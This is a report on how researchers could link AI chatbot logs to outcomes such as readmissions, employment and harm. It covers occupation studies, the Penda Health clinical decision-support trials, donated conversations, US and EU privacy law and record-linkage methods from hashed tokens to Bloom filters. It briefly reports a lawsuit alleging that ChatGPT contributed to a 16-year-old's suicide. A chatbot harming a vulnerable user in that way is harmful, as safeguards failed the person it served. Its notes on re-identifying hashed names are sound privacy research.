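The American researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used a looser join that requires no identifiers. They took records from ADP, a payroll company, and sorted workers by how much of their occupation's work AI could in theory do. According to the summary in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025), they found in 2025 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 6% between late 2022 and mid-2025, while employment among older workers in the same occupations rose. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), they reported that employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

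These data link workers to AI only by job title, so a 23-year-old programmer counts as exposed even if her employer has banned chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard could test whether this matters because they knew which workplaces encouraged chatbot use. They found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed Danish occupations, but it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

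The Danish result counts against the simplest explanation, that firms adopt chatbots and then stop hiring juniors. It does not settle whether AI has reduced junior hiring in the United States. The Danish records end in December 2024, and workers' reports of their employer's policy imperfectly measure what the firm did with AI. Firms might also hire fewer juniors because they expect AI to do the work later. Other studies that compare occupations have produced conflicting results. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* finds higher earnings in more exposed occupations and little or no effect on unemployment. It also cites work by Dominski and Lee that associates rising exposure with lower employment and shorter hours.

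### One clinic network with both records

A deployer that builds an AI tool into its own record system can skip most of the matching. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, did this with AI Consult, a tool that patients never see and that checks a clinician's work during a visit. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the record system sends the notes so far to a language model. A green result means no concern, a yellow one is advisory, and a red one opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

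*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. The researchers came mainly from Penda and OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used. Independent physicians reviewed de-identified notes from a selection of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. If the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, however, those reductions could overstate the improvement in care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

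In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. According to ReachMD, a medical news service, they randomised 103 clinical officers, giving 52 the tool and 51 the same record system without it. The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, a combination of bad events that experts confirmed case by case. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls it one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes and not only clinicians' performance.

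Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with the tool and 2.0% without it. The difference was not significant, and hospital admissions and deaths were similar in the two groups. Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate, and the researchers attributed no serious adverse event to the tool.

Of all the studies that joined AI use to outcomes, this trial provides the most direct evidence on physical harm, but its estimate is imprecise because treatment failure was rare. If the two groups were about equal in size, a rough calculation puts the true difference between 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with the tool and 0.8 points more. The upper end would be a relative increase of more than a third. The real range is probably wider because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, which the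 calculation ignores.

The result is also specific to the system tested. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the trial used GPT-4o, which was already old when the results came out in summer 2026. The tool also advised trained staff, who could ignore it, whereas the hospital group's assistant talks to patients at home, with nobody in between to catch a mistake.

The trial needed very little from OpenAI because Penda controlled access to the tool, which was the exposure, and held the notes in its own system. Few deployers are in this position with a consumer chatbot. In September 2026, ChatGPT gained a connection to records in Epic, a system that many hospitals use. This could make it easier to link outputs to medical records, but evaluators would still need later outcomes and a comparison group.

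### Donated and disclosed conversations

Users can download their own ChatGPT history and give it to researchers, which avoids the need for a provider's cooperation. *Data donation*, as researchers call this, gives them the full text with the owner's agreement. Recent studies have recruited donors in quite different ways:

- *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) used a year of complete ChatGPT histories from 36 undergraduates at one American university, who answered campus flyers and received up to $20.
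- For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), the data company Measure Protocol paid people who chose to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories and passed on de-identified conversations, including some about health and money.
- *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a different study from the OpenAI paper with the same main title, recruited people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. A script removed names and contact details on the donor's own device before the upload.

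None of the three studies linked conversations to a later outcome. The Clickworker study came closest, linking several years of each donor's conversations to their age, gender and country. The undergraduate study collected no such details, so its donors' fields of study are unknown.

Researchers could also ask donors for permission to look up their medical records. Getting a representative group of donors is harder. People may decline because their conversations embarrass them, or may delete the worst ones before donating. Anyone who died after bad advice cannot take part. Paid participants from a task website probably differ from other users in income and how much they use computers.

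A larger sample does not correct this bias. Suppose 1,000 of the hospital group's patients were advised to wait and 1,000 were advised to seek care, and 100 in each group came back to hospital, so the advice made no difference. Now suppose that 40% of the patients who waited and came back donate their conversations because they are angry, while only 10% of everyone else does. Of the 130 donors who were advised to wait, 40 came back, a rate of 31%. Of the 100 donors who were advised to seek care, 10 came back, a rate of 10%. Advice to wait would seem to triple readmissions even though it had no effect. If the angriest patients refused to donate instead, the error would run the other way and could hide real harm.

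Lawsuits involve the most extreme selection of cases. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. Their complaint quotes his conversations with ChatGPT and alleges that the chatbot contributed to his death. OpenAI has denied responsibility. A case like this can link one person's conversations to the outcome in far more detail than a statistical study would, and can show how a safeguard worked or failed over months of use.

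But a lawsuit, like the bromide case report, can't show how often such conversations lead to harm, because the provider keeps the logs of people who had similar conversations and weren't harmed. A court also decides what happened to one person, based on the evidence and legal standard in that case, rather than estimating an average effect.

### Comparing the routes

The hospital group's doctors want to know whether advice to wait led to more readmissions. They could answer more of that question with some routes than with others.

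| Route | Where the exposure comes from | Where the outcome comes from | Use for the doctors' question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean room | Provider's logs | Another organisation's file | Could test the advice itself, if the regional register took part |
| Consent with study accounts | Provider's logs | Questionnaires | Could test the advice, but only among volunteers who stay in the study |
| Survey joined to a register | People's own answers | Official records | Could compare users with non-users; patients may misremember the advice |
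| Comparison of occupations or regions | A score or total for the group | Payroll or other totals | Weak, since the patients who came back may not have used the assistant |
| Deployer's own system | Deployer's records | Deployer's records and follow-up | Good for the effect of access; misses admissions elsewhere unless someone follows patients up |
| Donated conversations | Users' downloaded histories | Donors' reports, or records they agree to share | Shows the exact advice, with severe selection |
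| Litigation | Logs in evidence | The harm in dispute | One person's case, with no rate |

The strongest results so far came from studies that did not use the text of conversations. Humlum and Vestergaard needed to know only who used a chatbot, and Agweyu and colleagues only which clinicians had the tool. Researchers who had the text, or labels made from it, mostly had weak outcome measures or none. This pattern is a problem for the doctors, who need both the content of the advice and a reliable record of what happened next to test their suspicion about one kind of reply.

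The studies that best matched AI use to outcomes planned the matching in advance. Statistics Denmark drew its sample from the register, OpenAI and MIT issued the accounts, and Penda ran the tool inside the patient's record. The hospital group let patients sign up under any name, so it now has thousands of conversations under names such as "Annie Berg" that may not match the names in patient records.

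## Getting permission, and who could require a join

Before anyone compares Annie Berg's account with Anna Berg's hospital record, the hospital group and the provider need permission to use both records for this purpose. Replacing the names with codes helps, but a coded record often still counts as personal data in law, and the same record can be personal data for one organisation and not for another. The doctors also can't count on the law to make the provider cooperate, because none of the main US or EU rules described here requires a company to join its AI logs to records of what later happened to people.

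### Health records in the United States

The Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs how US hospitals and insurers share medical records, but it does not restrict health information that no longer identifies anyone. Section 164.514 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*) gives a hospital two ways to de-identify its records.

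Under *safe harbour*, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, account numbers, most of the zip code and every part of a date except the year. It also must not know that what remains could identify someone. Under *expert determination*, a person with suitable statistical knowledge decides that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone is very small, and documents the analysis.

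Safe harbour would damage the doctors' study. The group could report its outcome without a date, as a yes or no for readmission within 30 days, but the doctors would still need exact dates to check that the advice came before the readmission.

The rule also lets a hospital give each record a code so that it can find the patient again, but the code must not be "derived from or related to information about the individual", and the hospital must keep the means of re-identification to itself. A random number passes this test, but a *token*, which two organisations can each compute from the same name and date of birth, does not.

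Tokens made from names therefore usually go through expert determination. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) treats a code as identifying if it comes from a hash function (a one-way scrambling formula) without a secret key, because the recipient could work out whose it is. An expert can approve codes made with a key, provided that nobody discloses the key, even to the data's recipients. If the provider has the key so that it can code its own users' names, it should not also receive the hospital's de-identified file. Under HHS guidance, a hospital also fails the safe harbour test if it has learned that the recipient holds a table for identifying the records. The provider's sign-up list and the key together would come close to being such a table.

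A *limited data set* may suit the doctors better. It can keep full dates, towns and zip codes, but not names, phone numbers or medical record numbers. The hospital may share it only for research, public health or health care operations, and the recipient must agree not to identify or contact anyone. The list of forbidden identifiers omits safe harbour's catch-all for other unique codes, which seems to make a token easier to include. Researchers can also apply to use identifiable records, with each patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board.

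Most conversations with consumer chatbots fall outside HIPAA. Its Privacy Rule applies to health plans, most health care providers, the clearinghouses that process their transactions, and the "business associates" that handle patient information for them. A company that offers a chatbot to the public is usually none of these. HIPAA protects a hospital's record of a man's admission, but not the conversation he has at home with a chatbot about his salt intake. *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that members of Congress proposed in June 2026 to ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems. Such a ban would not by itself give researchers access to the data.

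The provider in the invented case, however, runs the assistant for a hospital group, which probably makes it a business associate under HIPAA. If so, it could not even de-identify the conversations unless its agreement with the group allowed it. A study of failed courses or dismissals would mostly come under other laws, because HIPAA's definition of protected health information excludes education records covered by their own federal privacy law and employment records that a hospital keeps as an employer.

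### Coded data in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identified or identifiable person and treats pseudonymisation as a safeguard. In January 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, said that pseudonymised data remain personal if someone could use additional information to trace them to an individual, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025).

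The EU's highest court qualified that position in September 2025, in a case about a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced the names with codes and passed some of the comments to Deloitte, a consultancy. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would share their comments with Deloitte.

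In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that coded data may not be personal for a recipient if the codes effectively prevent that recipient from identifying anyone. But the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which had collected people's comments and sent them to Deloitte in coded form, could identify the people who commented. Its duty to inform them applied when it collected the comments, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court also held that opinions are necessarily linked to the people who express them. Patients are likely to express many opinions to an assistant.

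The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in the same words, according to Baker Botts in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*. Under the ruling, using codes does not excuse the hospital group from telling patients who will receive their data.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft open for comment until 30 October 2026, apply the ruling to the GDPR. In one example, a hospital sends patient records without direct identifiers to an independent research institute, which decides for itself how to use them. Whether the records are personal for the institute depends on whether the institute could find out who the patients are. In another example, a retailer hires an agency to analyse customer records. The records are personal for the retailer, so they are also personal for the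 agency, which works on the retailer's behalf.

A contractor that matched coded records on the hospital group's instructions would be like the agency, and the GDPR would apply to its work. A university that received the matched file for its own research would be like the institute. The university might still be able to identify patients, because the file would combine symptoms, advice and admission dates, and the EDPB considers detailed records of individuals easier to trace.

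Under the draft, data are anonymous if no one can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something about the person. Data that fail any of these three tests need further analysis. A file with codes designed for matching seems likely to fail the linking test, at least for anyone who has the other file and the key.

European regulators accept that organisations may link pseudonymised data. In its guidance on pseudonymisation, the EDPB (2025) describes a data centre that collects health data from hospitals and workplace hazard records from a labour agency. The centre links them for long-term research in a way that prevents its staff and the researchers from attributing the data to individuals. This would be close to the join the doctors want if an AI company replaced the labour agency, although an example in guidance does not give anyone permission.

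The guidance may change. The EDPB consulted 115 participants in December 2025 while revising it, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*. The GDPR's definition of personal data looks more settled. In spring 2026, the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, welcomed the removal of a proposed new definition that she said would have created legal uncertainty, MLex reported.

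The European Health Data Space, a regulation that the EU adopted in 2025, should eventually give researchers a more regular way to get the outcome records. They will apply to a national health data access body for a permit, analyse the records in a *secure processing environment*, and take away only results that do not identify anyone. As adopted, most of the rules on research use apply from March 2029. The regulation covers health records and registers, and some data from medical devices and wellness apps. A general chatbot's logs do not clearly fit any of its categories, so the doctors might get the readmission records this way but not the chatbot's advice.

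### Consent and contracts

Both a provider's promises to business customers and privacy law can block sharing. Rao and colleagues quote Pratt and Tanjaya's warning that activity logs may contain personal data "which cannot legally be shared without consent".

The law sometimes allows the use of personal data without consent. The GDPR has other legal grounds, including public-interest tasks, and it allows research on health data without consent if national or EU law provides for it with suitable safeguards. Under HIPAA, review boards can waive authorisation. But a company that relied on consent when it collected the conversations, or told users that it would not share them, can't simply switch to another ground because a researcher asks.

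Asking for consent is easier before a study than afterwards. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* describes an approach that would suit an assistant with new patients every week. Patients can give *broad consent* to an area of research at the start, and researchers can ask again about each project once they know its purpose, as part of *dynamic consent*. The hospital group could put the first request on its sign-up screen. It would have to write to patients who have already gone home, and those who came back sicker may be more or less willing than others to agree. Consent does not remove the need for the safeguards that the EDPB recommends, which include pseudonymisation and secure processing environments.

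In the invented case, the hospital group can release the provider from its contractual promise, because the provider made that promise to the group. Patients keep their own rights, whatever the two organisations agree. A study across many hospitals would be harder, because the provider would need a release from each one, and hospitals that suspect a problem with their own care might refuse.

An employer's contract also doesn't cover some of its employees' AI use. Rao and colleagues note that workers sometimes use AI services through personal accounts even when their employer offers an approved tool. If an insurance clerk pastes a claim into a personal chatbot account, the insurer's contract gives it no right to the conversation, and the insurer may not know the conversation exists.

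### What the law could compel

The EU's AI Act places the heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. These include AI for recruitment, marking exams and emergency triage, among other purposes, and AI in many regulated products such as medical devices. The hospital group's assistant might be high-risk if its maker intends it to judge symptoms, but a general chatbot is not high-risk merely because people ask it about their health. In the Act, "provider" means whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. That could be the model provider, or the hospital group if it put its own name on the assistant.

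| Provision | What it requires | What it does not require |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems monitor them, report risks to the provider and keep the logs they control for at least six months | Following people up after they leave the hospital, school or job |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime | Deployers or registers supplying records of individual outcomes |
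| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them | Searching for harms that nobody has connected with the system |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Very large online platforms and search engines give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks | Matching users to outside records |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(11) | Google shares search data with competing search engines, after anonymising its users' personal data | Access for safety research |
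| California's companion chatbot law | Operators send reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Information on what happened to individual users |

Under Article 73, the provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The doctors are trying to make the same judgment. If a patient dies after an assistant tells her to wait and her family mentions the conversation, the provider may have to report. If 20 extra patients per 1,000 come back with infections that could have had other causes, perhaps no single case will look like an incident. For medical devices the duty is narrower, because device law has its own system for reporting harm.

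Article 26 is also less useful than it seems. The hospital group agreed not to receive the text of the conversations, so it may control few logs. Keeping logs for six months is long enough to study readmissions within 30 days if the study starts promptly, but not to study harms that take years to appear.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) gives August 2026 as the start of these duties for high-risk systems, which was the Act's original timetable. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until, at the latest, 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so a study plan can't rely on the August 2026 date. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have separate duties on serious incidents. Papakonstantinou and colleagues find no standard, mandatory channel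 for reporting AI failures in the United States, and no general duty on deployers to monitor the systems they use.

The Digital Services Act is the closest precedent for access by outsiders. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which can require a platform to provide data. The Act's strictest duties apply only to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, and an AI assistant does not automatically count as either. Platforms must also comply with the GDPR when they provide the data. In September 2026, the EDPB adopted final guidelines on how the two laws interact.

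The order to Google shows that a regulator can make a company hand over records much like chatbot prompts. The order, which Rijo (2026) dates to 16 July 2026 in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, requires Google to share what people searched for and which results they clicked on, so that other search engines can compete. Talus (2026), commenting on the plan for the EDPB, cautioned that the measures might not be enough to achieve anonymisation in other circumstances. The order is also a poor model for linkage, because Google must anonymise the data about its users before sharing them, which should remove the details needed to match a search to a hospital admission.

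### Who should run such a system, and who should pay

Stein and colleagues want governments to take the lead. Governments can require reporting, act as a neutral party and pay for follow-up. Voluntary requests are more flexible, but they depend on goodwill, so the companies that supply the most data may not be the ones that most need study. Stein and colleagues cite British examples of both approaches. Payment companies voluntarily give the Office for National Statistics regular totals, and the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the office require businesses to answer its surveys. These powers work best when officials know exactly what to request. Asking every AI company for "data on harm" would produce little of use, but the doctors could ask for the date and type of advice in every conversation about a new symptom.

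Companies could instead run the system themselves. In August 2026 the Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit that had advised the Raine family's lawyers, proposed that AI companies build a shared framework through which researchers could query all their data. The companies hold the best records of how people use current models. Researchers now need contacts inside a company to get access, which is usually temporary, and they may hesitate to publish unflattering results about a company they depend on. A shared framework would solve the access problem, but researchers might still hesitate to publish such results if companies could withdraw. They would also have to trust that the data were complete. The Center acknowledges that the plan depends on whether the leading companies want it.

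The Center also proposes that users donate their conversations through better and more private tools than exist today. Donation needs no company's approval and can provide great depth. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* that Jared Moore of Stanford University and his colleagues analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people to study delusions. Their research relied partly on the Human Line Project, which collects chat logs from people who have had delusions or psychosis linked to AI. The Center accepts that larger-scale donations would still suffer from selection bias.

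Privacy is the most serious objection to all three approaches. A joined file would contain what a person confided to an AI model and what happened to that person afterwards. Neither organisation holds both today. If a government ran the system, people might also fear that the police or immigration authorities would one day use it.

Researchers can avoid the join where a simpler design would do, such as randomising access to the assistant. Where the question requires individual conversations, the organisations can share labels instead of text, keep the coded records in a secure environment and release only totals. The US drug regulator's Sentinel system goes further. Researchers send it questions, and the health data stay with the hospitals and insurers that hold them. These measures reduce the risk of identification but don't eliminate it. HHS acknowledges that even properly de-identified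 records carry a very small risk, and researchers have traced supposedly anonymous records to people. The Center believes that leaving the data solely with AI companies is more dangerous, but it gives no measurement of either risk.

Companies may also refuse because they worry that usage figures are commercially sensitive. Stein and colleagues reply that limited publication might increase competition. The doctors' study would reveal much less about usage, because it concerns one product in one hospital group.

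A provider may worry more about what the study finds. Papakonstantinou and colleagues observe that a company that documents its product's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, a risk it could avoid by saying little. They propose independent certification, so that buyers and investors could reward companies that demonstrate good results. Certification might persuade companies with safe products to take part, but those with the most to hide could stay away. This is a good argument for compulsory studies, at least of products that millions of people use for medical advice. Promising to keep every finding confidential would make companies more willing to cooperate, but Stein and colleagues warn that such promises have created conflicts between commercial interests and public safety in other industries.

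Stein and colleagues note that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives, and that independent researchers need both money and access. One way to address both concerns would be to charge AI companies a fee and let an independent body choose the questions and publish the answers. Hospitals and registers would also need some of the money, since their staff would have to prepare the outcome records.

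The hospital group is the provider's customer, so it can ask for a right to safety studies when it next renews the contract, without waiting for any of this. The contract would have to specify which details each side turns into codes and who keeps the secret key. Users of a consumer chatbot have no hospital to negotiate for them, so a study of their outcomes would depend on the company's goodwill, on donations or on a new law.

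## Turning identifiers into codes that can be matched

The coding rules in the hospital group's new contract can only use details that both sides hold. AI companies and hospitals often identify the same person by different details, which limits the choice of method.

### What each side knows about a person

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists name, contact details, date of birth and payment information among the account details the company collects. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists name, email address and phone number, and payment information from people who buy access. Hospitals usually hold a patient's legal name, birth date and home address. *Privacy preserving linkage using multiple match-keys* (Randall, Brown and colleagues, 2019) tested linkage methods on Australian hospital and emergency records that contained these details and each patient's sex.

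The two sets of records may therefore share only a name and perhaps a birth date. An email address would often settle the match, but the hospital may not have one, or may have the patient's daughter's. An account name can be a nickname or made up, and the name on the payment card may be a parent's. Hospital records have gaps too. A third of the 6.7 million New South Wales admission records in Randall and colleagues' largest dataset had no surname.

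Some AI companies now check who their users are. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* explains that from July 2026 the company may ask people with consumer accounts to confirm their age or identity. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that this can involve collecting a government ID, including its number and the holder's date of birth. These details would be more reliable than what users type at sign-up, but Anthropic asks only some users for them.

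Accounts that an employer pays for pose a different problem because they identify the employee. Elastic, a software company whose product collects logs from ChatGPT Enterprise, publishes a sample sign-in entry that contains the employee's email address and user ID. The conversation logs record who wrote each message and what it contained. If a doctor asks about a patient, the log identifies the doctor but may describe the patient only as "83-year-old woman, short of breath". OpenAI keeps these logs for at most 30 days, so a hospital that may want them later has to copy them before then.

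Penda Health avoided this problem because its AI tool ran inside the patient record, as Korom and colleagues describe. The hospital group's tool does not, and its provider has a patient listed as Annie Berg at her old postcode, while the hospital has her as Anna Berg at her new one.

### A number that both sides hold

If both files contain the same reliable personal number, matching is simple. The Danish study of chatbot use and pay worked this way. *Leveraging real-world data for safety signal detection and risk management* (Gavin, Sundermann and Wieland, 2025) cites a review of more than 70 articles that linked clinical trials to routine records. Almost all the linkages relied on direct identifiers such as a British NHS number or a US Social Security number. Gavin and colleagues argue that coded identifiers would be easier to use on a large scale. Gavin works for Datavant, which sells software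 for making them.

A shared number still works after someone marries or moves, but a single wrong digit can prevent a match. The law may also forbid using the number. Schmidlin, Clough-Gorr and Spoerri (2015), in *Privacy Preserving Probabilistic Record Linkage (P3RL)*, explain that newer Swiss datasets contained a social security number that researchers could not legally use across organisations. AI companies rarely have such a number. If they check a user's identity, the number they collect might come from a passport or driving licence, which a hospital has no reason to record.

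### Hashes

A *hash function* turns any text into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody can feasibly calculate the text from the code. Two organisations can therefore hash the same email address and compare the codes without exchanging the address.

OpenAI already uses coded identifiers to measure advertising. Its *Conversions API* guide tells advertisers to remove spaces around a customer's email address, convert it to lower case and apply SHA-256, a standard hash function. According to OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement*, hashed contact details can help the company connect a purchase to an earlier click on an ad in ChatGPT. Advertisers see results for a campaign, not for individuals. This links ads to sales, so it has no direct bearing on harm, but it shows that a large AI company can match its users to events recorded elsewhere when it has a commercial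 reason to.

A plain hash protects people poorly, because anyone can hash a list of likely names or addresses and look for matching codes. Fewer than 400,000 surnames are in use in Australia (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2018, *Options for encoding names for data linking*), and a computer can hash them all in seconds.

A *keyed hash* also requires a secret key. The organisations that hold the data agree on the key and keep it from the *linkage unit*, the party that compares the codes. Without the key, the linkage unit cannot hash a list of names to see which codes they produce, but anyone who has the key can. The Australian Bureau of Statistics had promised to encode census names in a way that was "not reversible". Culnane and colleagues, who were advising the bureau, explained that this was impossible if it also wanted to match individual names, because anyone who can check an encoded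 name against "Teague" can check it against every other name too.

Hashing also gives similar spellings very different codes. The German surname Grün, for example, is often written Gruen. In an example from Schmidlin and colleagues, the keyed hash of Grün begins 301C36 and that of Gruen begins 5DAB21, so the linkage unit cannot tell that the names were almost the same.

Careful preparation prevents some of these failures. In the Swiss method, the linkage centre writes the rules for cleaning names without seeing the names. Each site replaces most letters with Z or z and most digits with 9, so that "Berg" becomes "Bzzz". The centre can then see whether a site puts two surnames in one field or numbers where names should be. Its rules also convert nicknames to standard forms, which could turn Annie into Anna before hashing. To check that both sites used the same key and procedure, the centre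 compares their codes for a secret test word.

Errors in dates are fairly predictable. Schmidlin and colleagues found that 17% to 19% of the errors in linked birth dates were differences of a single day, so their sites also hash the day before and the day after the recorded birth date. The sites hash the day and month separately too, so that the linkage centre can recognise a date with the two swapped.

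### Tokens made from several fields

Hashing only a surname gives many people the same code, but if every available detail is hashed together, an error in any one of them prevents a match. A multi-field token is a compromise that combines a few details or parts of them.

*All of Us*, a US health research programme with more than 850,000 participants, used two such tokens to find its participants in insurance claims held by a company called Swoop. Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program*, give the recipes:

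- **Token 1:** surname + first initial + sex at birth + date of birth
- **Token 2:** Soundex code of surname + Soundex code of first name + sex at birth + date of birth

Soundex is an old method of coding names roughly by their sound. It keeps the first letter, ignores vowels and gives similar consonants the same digit. Smith and Smyth both become S530, and Anna and Annie become A500. Datavant's software hashed each combined string, and Swoop counted two records as a match only if both tokens were identical.

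Suppose the hospital has Anna Berg and the other file has the same sex and birth date:

| Name in the other file | Token 1 | Token 2 | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annie Berg, at an old address | Same | Same | Yes |
| Anna Burg | Different | Same | No |
| Hanna Berg | Different | Different | No |
| Anna Lind, her name before marriage | Different | Different | No |

The spelling "Burg" doesn't change the Soundex code, but the match still fails because Token 1 requires the exact surname. Requiring both tokens to match is stricter than requiring either one alone. The old address doesn't affect the result because neither token includes it.

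But the hospital group's provider could not make these tokens because it never asked patients for their sex. OpenAI's list of account details does not include sex either.

Yang and colleagues tried to match 472,877 participants. The software could not turn the details of 0.5% of them into tokens. Another 3.5% were excluded because they shared both tokens with someone else in the programme. Twin sisters named Anna and Anne, for example, would share both. Swoop found 95% of the remaining participants in its claims, compared with 41% of participants in an earlier attempt. These figures count all matches, whether or not they were correct.

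Britain's Office for National Statistics instead accepted a match on any one of several codes. According to Culnane and colleagues, it made 11 codes per person from different parts of the name, birth date, postcode and sex, and at least 98% of the values of each code were unique. A woman who changed her surname could still match on a code that left the surname out. Accepting any one code finds more true matches but also increases the chance of a false one.

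Australia's Statistical Linkage Key is a single code made from the second and third letters of the first name, the second, third and fifth letters of the surname, the date of birth and the sex. Anna and Annie both contribute "NN". Randall and colleagues note that organisations usually exchange this key without hashing it, which reveals the birth date and several letters of the name.

### Bloom filters and similar names

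Tokens forgive only the errors that their recipe anticipates. A more flexible method cuts each name into overlapping two-letter fragments and counts how many the names share:

- smith: **sm**, mi, it, **th**
- smyth: **sm**, my, yt, **th**

Each name has four fragments, and two of them are the same. The *Dice similarity* is twice the number of shared fragments, divided by the total number of fragments in the two names:

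Dice similarity = (2 × 2) / (4 + 4) = 0.5

Identical names score 1, and names with no fragment in common score 0.

*Privacy-preserving record linkage using Bloom filters* (Schnell, Bachteler and Reiher, 2009) showed how to estimate this score from encoded names. A *Bloom filter* is a row of bits that all start at 0. To encode a name, a data holder puts each fragment through several hash functions. Each function gives the position of a bit, which the data holder sets to 1. The other data holder uses the same functions and the same secret key, so the fragment "sm" sets the same bits in both files. The linkage unit then calculates the Dice similarity from the 1s without seeing any letters.

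Schnell and colleagues compare SMITH and SMYTH using a row of 30 bits and two hash functions. They add a blank at each end of a name, which gives more weight to its first and last letters. Each name then has six fragments, and the two names share four, so their similarity is 0.67. In the encoded versions, SMITH has 11 bits set to 1 and SMYTH has 10, with 8 in the same positions. Their similarity is therefore (2 × 8) / (11 + 10), or 0.76, which is higher than 0.67 because different fragments sometimes land on the same bit. Longer rows make this less common. When Schnell and colleagues tested rows of 1,000 bits with up to 25 hash functions, the encoded names performed almost as well as the originals.

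The score measures only similarity in spelling. Without the added blanks, Anna and Annie score 0.57, while Anna and Hanna, who are more likely to be different people, score 0.86. Bob and Robert score 0.29, so data holders still need to standardise nicknames before encoding them.

They must also decide how many fields to put into one filter. With a separate filter for each field, the linkage unit can ignore a missing first name and give the surname more weight than the suburb. Putting all the fields into one filter makes individual fields harder to pick out, but it works poorly when details are missing.

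Bloom filters protect names less well than multi-field tokens do. Common names and fragments produce common bit patterns, and researchers have used these patterns to recover encoded names. Culnane and colleagues observe that the tolerance for errors comes from the fragments, not from the Bloom filter, so linkers can compare the fragments in a more secure way.

Other researchers have proposed replacements for the filter. *Tabulation hashing* uses parts of a hash to look up random bits in tables, and *two-step hashing* converts patterns of bits into numbers. Vaiwsri and Ranbaduge say in *Embedding based Encoding Scheme for Privacy Preserving Record Linkage* (2025) that a published attack works against both. They instead train a small language model to represent each fragment as a list of numbers, then convert the numbers into bits. They report better accuracy and protection than earlier methods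 for short entries such as names, but attackers have had much less time to study their scheme.

### Adding up the evidence

A linkage unit may find that two records have the same birth date, similar first names and different postcodes. It needs a rule for deciding whether they belong to the same person. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard one in 1969. It uses two probabilities for each field:

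- *m* is the chance that the field agrees when two records belong to the same person.
- *u* is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people.

The linkage unit converts these into weights:

agreement weight = log₂(m / u)

disagreement weight = log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u))

Suppose surnames agree in 95% of true pairs and 1% of false pairs. Agreement then adds log₂(95), or about 6.6, to the pair's score. Disagreement adds log₂(0.05 / 0.99), or about −4.3. Each point doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person. Sex has a low agreement weight, around 1, because about half of false pairs agree on it by chance.

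With invented but plausible probabilities, the comparison of Annie Berg's account with Anna Berg's hospital record looks like this:

| Field | True pairs that agree | False pairs that agree | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 95% | 1% | Differs | −4.3 |
| Surname | 95% | 1% | Agrees | +6.6 |
| Date of birth | 95% | 0.01% | Agrees | +13.2 |
| Postcode | 80% | 1% | Differs | −2.3 |
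| **Total** | | | | **13.2** |

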